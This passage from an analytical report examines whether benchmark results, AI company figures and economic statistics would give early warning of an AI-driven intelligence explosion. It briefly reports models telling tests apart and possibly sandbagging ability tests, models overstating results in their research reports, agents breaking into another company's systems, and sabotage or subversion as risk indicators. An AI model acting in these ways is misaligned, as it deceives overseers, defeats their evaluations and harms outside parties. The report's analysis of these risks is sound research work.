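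On the new tests, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 3 hours to over 12. Mythos Preview, about four and a half months later, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. A horizon of exactly 16 hours would be a threefold increase, or a doubling about every 85 days, which is close to the trend since 2024. But Mythos Preview might have been far above the trend, because METR's tasks could not reliably measure anything longer, as METR noted when it added the result in May 2026.

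Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index also grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change coming in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. The index has large error bars too. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which covers more than five months of progress at the 15.5 points a year that Anthropic's models had been gaining.

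AI progress has already had one lasting acceleration, and AI doing AI research probably didn't cause it. Epoch AI notes that it roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning. At Anthropic, AI was writing only a few per cent of the code at the start of 2025. A forecaster who treated any lasting acceleration as the start of an intelligence explosion would have concluded in 2024, probably wrongly, that one had begun.

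In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection to using charts like these to detect acceleration. An extra point on a benchmark may represent a trivial improvement or an enormous one, unlike a degree on a thermometer, which is the same step anywhere on the scale. Lewis argues that if scores only put models in order, they can't show whether progress is accelerating. For example, scores of 10, 20 and 40 in successive years show accelerating progress if we count points but steady progress if we count doublings.

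The objection is strongest against any single chart and weaker when measures with different units bend at about the same time, as time horizons and Epoch's index did in 2024. It is weaker still for quantities with natural units, such as the computing power needed to train an AI to a fixed level of performance. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that rate doubled and stayed there, few people could attribute the acceleration to the choice of scale. But this series would provide little information about how good the best AI was becoming.

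### Tests that run out

A benchmark stops measuring progress once AI can do nearly all of it, however fast AI is still improving. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of a benchmark on which AI reproduced research results about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top fifteen months later. In a takeoff, scores on existing tests would reach their maximum sooner and then stop rising, so faster progress could briefly look like a slowdown.

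The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, but these are expensive because METR pays skilled people to do each task to find out how long it takes. Suppose it wanted 30 tasks that each take a month of work, or 167 hours, and had three people attempt each one. That is about 15,000 hours, or $1.5 million at $100 an hour, not counting task design. If the time horizon were 16 hours in April 2026 and kept doubling every 89 days, it would reach a month in about ten months. The new tests might then be close to their ceiling by the time they were ready, and a takeoff would leave even less time to prepare them.

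METR has already had to rely on estimates from staff or other experts for how long people take on 26 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Only the other five had been timed. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's list of limitations, mentions a colleague's worry that systematic errors in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. At 89 days per doubling, a year contains 4.1 doublings. If the estimates for long tasks were twice the true times, and those for shorter tasks were right, the error would account for one of those doublings, and the true doubling time would be about 118 days.

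The choice of statistical method seems to matter less. For example, METR (2026) found in *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* that treating tasks longer than eight hours as eight-hour tasks would lower its 50% time horizons by 10 to 15%, which is small compared with the error bars.

High reliability is harder to measure than the ability to do long tasks. An AI that fails half the time can be useful to a researcher who checks its work, but not to a company that wants to leave it unsupervised for a month. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete 99% of the time, would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. If 2% of the tasks were flawed, even a perfect AI would score 98%, and its estimated 99% time horizon would be zero. Forecasters therefore have the least data on the level of reliability that full automation would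 require.

### Good scores and useful work

Benchmark tasks are easier to mark than most real work, and often easier to do. METR's *Notes* summarises a study that found project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organisation tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on its index, met the standard it expects of employees.

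Training may widen this gap. Companies can also train AI on the kinds of tasks that a computer can mark automatically, so AI gets more practice at those than at tasks that are harder to mark. Performance also varies between fields. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involved using a computer by looking at the screen than for software and research tasks, partly because the models' visual perception was poor.

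Some of this matters less for an intelligence explosion than for the wider economy, because AI research takes place mainly on computers and much of it is easy to check. A model that can't use a badly designed website might still speed up AI research a great deal. A takeoff might therefore begin while forecasters were still discounting benchmark scores because AI was unimpressive at other work.

Models may also act differently when they are being tested. In a METR study from November 2026, AI investigators looked through 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the test was an obvious trap. This mainly undermines tests of alignment, since a model might behave well only when it recognises one. For forecasting a takeoff, the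 bigger worry is that a model could deliberately do badly on tests of ability. The study doesn't show that models do this, but recognising which kind of test they are taking would make it easier.

### What the AI companies report

Companies can measure AI research automation directly. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures showing that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But a person may still have planned and corrected every line of that code. The share of research work that AI did with only broad supervision is more relevant to a takeoff, and it rose from 1% to 26% between March and August.

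OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Until June 2026, its coding agents had worked fewer total hours than its research staff. By mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, and the typical researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices.

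An agent can spend eight hours achieving a week's progress or none, so running time is a poor measure of output. OpenAI's other figures are more informative. Agents became more successful between January and July at tasks of several lengths. But over half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was still a tiny part of the agents' work, and people still chose the research priorities. On the other hand, fewer researchers came to the sessions that several teams held to help with experiments, and one team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements.

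The companies' staff surveys are weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey revealed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster.

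METR tried to repeat that experiment with newer AI, but the method failed, partly because AI had become so useful. In a February update, METR (2026) reports that many programmers refused to take part because they would have had to work without AI half the time. Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would underestimate AI's effect. METR also couldn't reliably measure how long a task took when someone was running several agents at once.

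### Why more automation may not mean faster progress

In the strictest weak-link model, if AI does a share $s$ of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their old speed, work gets done $1/(1-s)$ times as fast. If AI took over 26% of all research work, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Taking over 80% of the coding might speed up research less. If coding took up a quarter of a researcher's time, AI would save a fifth of the researcher's time, and research would go 1.25 times as fast.

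Even these figures may be too high, because AI also does work that nobody would have done without it. OpenAI warns that its overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of activity. Its researchers are running more experiments than ever, but the company also has far more computing power than in 2025.

The same formula shows how a takeoff could surprise people who track automation. Raising AI's share of the work from 1% to 26% speeds research up by only about a third, while raising it from 98% to 99% doubles the speed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that automating the last task only people can do, such as choosing the direction of research, could accelerate progress dramatically but would hardly change the figures for how much work AI does.

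People who study these figures disagree about what they imply. Anthropic's contributors now add eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, infers from this that AI probably makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. In a standard economic model, if code accounts for a third of research output, eight times as much code doubles that output, since $8^{1/3} = 2$. A commenter objected that making code easier to produce lets a team test more ideas but doesn't give it good ones more often. Kwa says others at METR also disagree with the conclusion.

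The effect of staff productivity on the rate of AI progress is just as uncertain. Anthropic estimated that Mythos made its staff about four times as productive, and that doubling its rate of progress would take about a fortyfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that people working about five times as fast would be enough, and the AI Futures Project's model suggests about eight times. So even if Anthropic measured the fourfold gain correctly, it might be almost enough to double the rate of progress or far too small.

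Full automation might not cause a takeoff either. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues respond that diminishing returns to research, or a shortage of computing power, could prevent one. They also distinguish AI's progress at optimising AI research from its progress at most other valuable work, and the first could accelerate without the second.

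### Tests of AI as a researcher

To drive its own progress, AI would have to invent new methods as well as carry out people's plans. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen, and gave them thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are harder to interpret.

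Kirgis and colleagues found a similar weakness in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents two research questions that researchers had already answered in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both studies the agents produced.

These results are compatible with what the companies report, because OpenAI's agents mostly do tasks that a person has chosen and defined, whereas Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues left more of the thinking to the AI. But one training method and two research questions are a very small sample, and Chan and colleagues mention cases in which AI did better. In one, it worked alone and found better solutions than human experts to an AI safety problem. In others, it predicted better than experts which research ideas would work. Nobody has shown that AI can regularly do this well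 on the problems that limit progress at the leading companies.

A failed test also goes out of date quickly. If one model achieves 15% of a gain, its successor may achieve all of it, as AI's rapid progress on mathematics problems showed. Repeating Epoch AI's test with a series of models, each on a method it couldn't have seen, would be one of the more direct ways to see a takeoff coming. It would be hard, though, to find enough new methods that are important, unpublished and cheap enough to test.

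### What outsiders can't see

Companies might not release the first AI able to drive a takeoff. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in the summer of 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Of the 20 who gave a clear view on what companies would do with AI that could do AI research, half expected them to keep it for internal use and a fifth expected them to release it. The rest thought it would depend on the company or the government. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the participants may have been unusually interested in the subject.

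Their most common reason for expecting secrecy was competition. Selling such a system would help a company's rivals with their research and use scarce computing power that the company could otherwise spend on improving its own AI. Researchers who disagreed thought companies would have to release their best models because investors want to see revenue. A company could earn revenue and still keep its best model private by selling smaller models trained to imitate it. Public benchmark scores would then keep rising, but more slowly than AI was improving inside the company.

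If a company uses each model for six months before releasing it, outsiders are six months behind. If progress became ten times as fast, they would be missing as much progress as now takes five years. METR adds to the delay because it publishes time horizons only for models that are already public. When it last listed the models it was missing, it had no estimate for some public ones, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

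Current reporting laws wouldn't solve this. Chan and colleagues found that these laws either don't properly cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to report. They suggest requiring companies to give standard figures to governments and outside auditors, and possibly placing independent inspectors inside the companies, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants.

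### Fourteen indicators

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures to track. It describes many of them as lagging indicators, because they measure automation that has already happened, and lists tests of ability as a possible leading indicator. But automation could come well before a takeoff, so some measures that lag automation might still give early warning of a takeoff. The last column shows whether each measure might do so.

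| | Indicator | Use in forecasting a takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI's scores on research tasks | Could lead |
| 2 | AI alone compared with people and mixed teams | Could lead |
| 3 | Whether oversight catches planted sabotage | Shows risk, not timing |
| 4 | Tests for misaligned behaviour | Shows risk, not timing |
| 5 | Computing power needed for a fixed score | Confirms |
| 6 | Staff views on AI and productivity | Could lead, but unreliable |
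| 7 | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Could lead |
| 8 | How researchers spend their time | Could lead |
| 9 | Defects in AI's work and when people find them | Shows risk, not timing |
| 10 | Attempts by AI to subvert research | Shows risk, not timing |
| 11 | Number and performance of researchers | Confirms late |
| 12 | How companies divide their computing power | Could lead |
| 13 | Computing power's share of research spending | Confirms, but ambiguous |
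| 14 | What AI may do without human approval | Could lead |

The second indicator may give the clearest early sign. As long as a person working with AI does better than AI alone, people are still contributing something that AI lacks. If adding a person stopped helping on a wide range of research tasks, one of the main limits on a takeoff would be gone. But these experiments are slow and expensive, and they can be as unrealistic as any other benchmark.

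Data on AI's role in important decisions and on what it is permitted to do would help for a similar reason. Choosing what to research is among the tasks most likely to remain a bottleneck, so it would be significant if managers began adopting AI's research plans unchanged. Permissions are easier to record but could mislead, since a rule that a person must approve each step does little to limit the AI if the person approves everything.

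A company that relied more on AI researchers would probably devote more computing power to running them, relative to what it used to serve customers. A breakdown of its computing power would be much more informative than the total. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power they used in one type of training fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of what was freed, so the total barely changed.

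The number of researchers a company employs could be misleading. As AI takes over the easier tasks, the people who do the remaining ones become more valuable, so the company might hire more of them until shortly before it needs none. A rise in the share of spending that goes to computing power is ambiguous too, because it also happens when a company trains a larger model or chips become more expensive.

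The fifth indicator comes closest to measuring a takeoff itself. If AI were speeding up research, the computing power needed to reach a given score should fall faster than before, and keep doing so. This faster fall would confirm a takeoff only once it had begun, and larger training runs or better data could also cause some of the fall. Forecasters would have a stronger case if they saw AI take over research decisions before the computing power needed began to fall faster.

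The indicators of risk could still affect the timing, because a company that found more defects or sabotage might slow down to check its AI's work. OpenAI did this for two weeks in the summer of 2026, pausing some training after its agents broke into another company's systems.

Companies already have data for several of these measures but may not want to share it. How a company divides its computing power is a commercial secret, and a company that feared regulation might understate how much of its work AI does. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that companies report to governments in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals, and that outsiders check the figures.

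*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said how high its published measures of research automation would have to go before it limited the work. Anthropic's safety policy does set a threshold for the resulting pace of AI progress, which is two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate within one year. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they were before. That is already close to the threshold, and METR's baseline period was probably faster than 2018–2024. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold may therefore depend on which measure of progress it uses.

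## Whether economic data would show a takeoff coming

An AI company might keep its best models private, but it could hardly hide a transformation of the economy. Governments have published the main economic statistics for decades and don't have to redesign them when a new model comes out. These statistics should eventually show the effects of transformative AI, but it is unclear whether they would do so early enough to be useful.

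### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether growth was about to accelerate sharply. The cost of computing had fallen by about 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, but that alone wouldn't speed up the economy, because businesses also need labour, energy and materials. In the 2017 draft, he argued that the outcome depends on how easily information technology can replace the other inputs.

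Economists use the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, to measure how readily businesses replace workers with computers. Suppose computers get cheaper relative to workers. If $\sigma$ is above 1, businesses switch to computers so heavily that computers take a growing share of their spending, and growth speeds up. If $\sigma$ is below 1, computers take a shrinking share, and the inputs that improve slowly eventually limit growth, as in the weak-link models of AI research.

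In the standard model, the split of income between capital (machines, software and buildings) and labour follows

$$\frac{\text{capital's share}}{\text{labour's share}} = c\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

where $K$ is the amount of capital after allowing for improvements in quality, $L$ is the amount of labour and $c$ is a constant. Nordhaus defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year, and in his simulation growth passed that level at about the time capital's share passed 80%.

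If capital's share starts at 40%, the ratio on the left has to rise sixfold to reach that point. With $\sigma = 1.25$, capital per worker must grow 7,776-fold, which takes 94 years at 10% a year. With $\sigma = 2$, it must grow 36-fold, which takes 38 years at the same rate. If $\sigma$ is below 1, more capital reduces capital's share. Nordhaus found that estimates of $\sigma$ for the whole economy were close to 1, and that the data couldn't reliably establish whether $\sigma$ was above or below 1.

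| Test | Result in the 2017 draft |
|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rising | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | Positive, but about a century away |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Negative |
| Information technology's share of capital rising | Positive, but over a century away |
| Fast productivity growth that official figures miss | Negative |

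He concluded that the singularity was "not near", and the published version kept that verdict. He also wrote that a future in which nearly all income goes to the owners of capital would "flash warning signals", giving people time to think about how to organise such a society.

The long delays in the table come from extending slow trends in a straight line, a method that people who expect a takeoff say will stop working. The delays also depend on how fast capital improves. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a staff paper from the US central bank, reports an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient every year. If all capital improved that fast, a 7,776-fold increase would take about eight years. This isn't a forecast, because AI is still a small part of the capital stock, but Nordhaus's dates could come much sooner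 if AI became a large part of it.

### Stanford's monthly tracker

Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab now runs a monthly version of this exercise. The lab keeps Nordhaus's tests of productivity, capital's share and information technology's share. It leaves out the elasticity of substitution and unmeasured productivity because they are hard to measure regularly, and the ratio of capital to output because it isn't sure which way that ratio should move. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise, but if machines made each other more productive, each unit of capital might eventually produce more output and the ratio would fall.

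The table gives the readings of 1 July 2026 from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026).

| Indicator | Evidence of a takeoff | Recent behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
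| Real interest rates | Mild | High, but not clearly outside the historical range |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Continuing a long rise |
| Capital's share along the electronics supply chain | Neutral | Flat or falling slightly |
| The highest such share in any industry | Neutral | Flat, below an earlier peak |
| Information equipment as a share of all business equipment | Mild | Back to early-2000s levels |
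| Software as a share of software and research | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong | Continuing a long rise |
| Growth in energy consumption | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |

Total factor productivity is the output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. The supply-chain measures trace each dollar spent on a product back through all its suppliers to calculate the share that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. A share of 100% would mean that no human labour went into the product or the machines that make it.

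In June, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated seven indicators neutral, three mild and two strong in what it then called the Takeoff Tracker. By July, only the rating for real interest rates had changed, from neutral to mild. The lab saw no decisive evidence of a takeoff in either month.

To rate an indicator, the lab estimates its trend and the typical ups and downs around it, usually from 1997 to 2019 data. It then simulates what would have happened if the series had stayed at its 2010 level, with the same ups and downs. An actual figure higher than 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence for a takeoff, and one higher than 95% counts as strong evidence. A figure in the bottom 20% counts as evidence against a takeoff.

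Because the comparison holds the trend flat from 2010, a series can be rated strong just by continuing to rise as it did before modern AI existed. Suppose a share has been rising by 0.3 percentage points a year and typically strays 2 points from its trend. The threshold for strong evidence would be about 3.3 points above the 2010 level, and the share would cross it around 2021 without rising any faster. The lab chose this method because it regards a persistent trend towards capital as evidence in itself. That is reasonable for measuring how far the economy has moved towards full automation, but detecting the start of a takeoff requires knowing whether the trend has become steeper. The lab itself describes both indicators rated strong as continuing their old trends.

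Some indicators should also look unusual by chance. If nothing had changed since 2010, each would have a 20% chance of a mild or strong rating, so we would expect two or three of the twelve to get one. Six did, and if the indicators were independent, the chance of six or more would be about 2%. But they overlap heavily, since three of them measure the share of information technology or software in capital. A pre-AI trend also accounts for both strong ratings. Information equipment's share was this large in the early 2000s too, after the internet boom, and no takeoff followed.

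### Interest rates as a forecast

Most of these statistics can only rise once AI has begun to change the economy. Real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) might rise earlier. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in twenty years have less reason to save now, so it takes higher interest rates to persuade them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) explains that theory therefore suggests long-term real rates would rise if people expected either abundance or extinction.

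A simple version of the standard formula is

$$r = \rho + \gamma g + x$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is people's impatience, $g$ is the growth they expect in their consumption, $\gamma$ is how strongly they prefer to spread consumption evenly over their lives, and $x$ is the yearly chance that everyone dies. If $\gamma$ is 1 and people start to expect growth of 10% a year instead of 2%, rates rise by 8 percentage points. A 3% yearly risk of extinction would add another 3.

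The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish developed this argument and tested the part about growth. Using inflation-protected bonds and surveys of expected inflation in many countries, they found that long-term real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. Nobody can test the part about extinction in the same way, because there are no past cases.

Real rates have risen. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) examined four estimates of the US natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. All four rose by about one percentage point from their lows in 2020 or 2021. That is much less than the formula gives for an expected takeoff, but it could still reflect a small chance of one. However, most of the rise came between 2021 and 2023, a period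 that began well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

To see whether AI was responsible for the rise, Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in the three days around each of 26 AI release dates. In those windows, the four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and central bank meetings explained none of it. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle.

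Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, had already found that bond yields fall when companies release new AI models. They concluded that the releases had made investors expect less growth, worry less about extinction, or both. A disappointing model could plausibly have either effect. But *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) extended the study to 30 releases and found that yields fell mainly around those that were good news for AI progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast, and that the falls lasted for weeks.

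A fall in bond yields after an AI model's release seems to conflict with the interest-rate argument, because faster AI progress should make investors expect more growth, and so raise yields. Perhaps investors expect the gains to go to other people and want to save in case they lose their jobs. Faster growth would also make it easier for the American government to repay its debts, which could make its bonds safer and lower their yields. Yields can also fall after a release while expectations of AI keep rising, if investors had expected even more from the model or had learned most of the good news in earlier months.

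Policymakers also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, who argues that AI will raise the natural rate by increasing investment and reducing saving. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the bank, thinks AI will hold down prices by expanding what the economy can produce, which would allow lower rates. In his 2017 draft, Nordhaus wrote that real rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated.

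Interest rates are therefore the most promising leading indicator in principle, but forecasters can't use them with much confidence until they know whether good news about AI raises or lowers rates. The change in Stanford's reading between June and July may have had nothing to do with AI.

### Whether output would double slowly first

Christiano expects weaker AI to transform the economy before the most powerful systems arrive. In his 2018 post, he made this testable by predicting that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Output now takes about twenty years to double. Doubling in four requires growth of about 19% a year, close to Nordhaus's threshold of 20%.

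The length of the warning depends on how quickly growth accelerates. Suppose the world economy grows by 3% in the first year and the growth rate then rises by half every year. Output doubles over the four years ending in year 7 and first doubles within a single year in year 10, so people get about three years' notice. If the growth rate instead rises tenfold every year, from 3% to 30% to 300%, output quadruples in year 3 without having doubled over any earlier four-year period. Christiano's prediction would then be wrong, and anyone waiting for a slow doubling would get no warning.

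Yudkowsky told Christiano that in his main scenario growth stays at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies. He expects slow institutions to keep weaker AI from having much effect, and some of it may not be good enough to matter anyway. For example, DeepMind's first AlphaFold was not good enough to start replacing other ways of working out proteins' shapes, but AlphaFold 2 was.

Yudkowsky argues that output could double over four years only if moderately capable AI spread through much of the economy and AI research went four more years without producing something that cut that period short. He thinks this combination is very unlikely.

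Kokotajlo has objected to using output to measure a takeoff for a different reason. He argued in 2020 that the most important moment is when people lose the ability to change course, and that this could happen before growth accelerates. For instance, an AI that was extremely good at persuasion could give one group lasting control of a government without enlarging the economy. If he is right, output could accurately measure a takeoff's economic effects and still not show that people had lost the ability to change course.

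Cheap AI could also have less effect on measured output than people expect. Nordhaus compared 89 kinds of consumer spending between 1929 and 2012 and found that products whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending over time. Suppose people spend 2% of their money on AI services, the price falls by 90%, and they buy five times as much. Spending on AI falls by half, and output rises by about 4% after the usual adjustment for prices. If the same thing happens again, output rises by only about 2%. (Spending on some information technology did grow as its price fell, so AI may turn out to be an exception.)

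Cunningham and colleagues think AI research could accelerate without AI getting much better at other work. In that case, a takeoff that had already begun inside a few companies would not show up in economic output. Output is more useful for telling whether a takeoff has reached the rest of the economy.

### Productivity, investment and jobs

Productivity would normally lag behind a takeoff, because businesses have to adopt AI and reorganise their work before each employee produces more. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the past decade (Fortune, 2026). He thought the economy was beginning to benefit from earlier investment in AI.

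That estimate relied partly on a large revision to the data. The government first reported that the United States added 584,000 jobs in 2025, then lowered the figure to 181,000. Since output had grown healthily, fewer new jobs implied higher productivity. One good year is also weak evidence of a new trend. If productivity growth typically differs from its average by one percentage point, chance alone would produce a year as good as 2025 about once a decade. Productivity growth was still neutral on the lab's own tracker in July, and Carollo and colleagues think the recent improvement mostly reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

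Investment should rise first, because companies have to buy chips and build data centres before they can run more AI. Carollo and colleagues report that American investment in data centres has risen sharply and will probably rise further as construction of announced projects picks up. This investment has already pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs, and AI's effects on prices have been large enough to raise overall inflation.

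But investment reflects what companies expect to earn, and they can be wrong. Heavy spending on data centres would come before an intelligence explosion, but also before an ordinary technology boom or a crash. Rising chip prices are ambiguous too, since they show both strong demand and a shortage that could slow a takeoff. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, according to Carollo and colleagues, which makes much of this investment a bet on future customers.

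Employment could give an early sign of AI's effects on office work. *AI Economic Indicators* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) uses payroll records from 25,000 American firms to compare jobs by how many of their tasks AI could help with. The table shows average yearly employment growth from November 2022 to April 2026.

| Workers | Jobs most exposed to AI | Jobs least exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
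| All ages | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| Aged 22 to 25 | −3.8% | +2.0% |

Among young workers, employment has fallen most in occupations such as software development and customer service. In the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). This age group made up only 7.4% of the sample. If about two thirds of them worked in those occupations, as was true of workers in general, the fall would be about half a per cent of total employment, which could easily go unnoticed in national figures.

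Economists disagree about whether AI caused the fall in junior hiring. The lab cites research showing that firms that adopted AI cut junior jobs more than firms that didn't. But a Danish study found the same pattern by age, and it was no stronger at firms that encouraged staff to use AI. Another study attributed the fall to remote work. Researchers at Yale found little relationship between exposure to AI and overall employment.

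Even if AI is causing the fall in junior employment, that fall would lag behind AI's capabilities and probably behind its use in AI research, since AI companies can automate their own work before other employers do. It might still come before the effects on older workers and total employment, because employers can stop hiring beginners more easily than they can dismiss experienced staff. The lab already sees a weaker version of the same pattern in workers up to age 34.

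### Readings that would change minds

Nordhaus, Narayanan and Kapoor would have good reason to reconsider if American productivity growth stayed well above 3% for several years. It was around 3% during the internet boom, so a few more years like 2025 would suggest another ordinary technology boom. Three years averaging 4% would be very hard to attribute to chance. The case for reconsidering would be stronger if capital's share of income also started rising faster than its old trend, or if it began to climb along the electronics supply chain. A rise in that supply chain would suggest that machines were starting to make machines with less human help, which didn't happen in past booms.

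Christiano would have to reconsider his case for continuity if AI were clearly doing nearly all AI research and world economic growth were still about 3% a few years later. He could attribute a short delay before growth sped up to slow adoption, but a long one would undermine his case.

Several years of 10% growth while people still controlled the AI systems would count heavily against Yudkowsky's main scenario. Growth close to its trend does little to support his view, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect it too. For example, someone might give equal odds to Yudkowsky's view, Narayanan and Kapoor's, and Christiano's. They might also put the chance that growth stays near its trend until AI can do most AI research at 95% under each of the first two views and 30% under Christiano's. If growth did stay near its trend until then, the probability of Christiano's view would fall from 33% to about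 14%, and the other two would rise to about 43% each.

The interest-rate argument would be more credible if real rates rose by several percentage points without a matching change in government borrowing, and rose most after impressive AI results. If yields keep falling after good news about AI, supporters of the argument will need a different theory of how bond markets would respond to a coming takeoff.

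A slow acceleration would also let economists test whether the future had become harder to predict. They have published forecasts of next year's growth for decades, so they could compare their errors at 3% growth with their errors at 10%. They would have to choose how to measure those errors. If they missed by one point at 3% growth and by three points at 10%, their error would have tripled in percentage points but fallen slightly as a share of growth.
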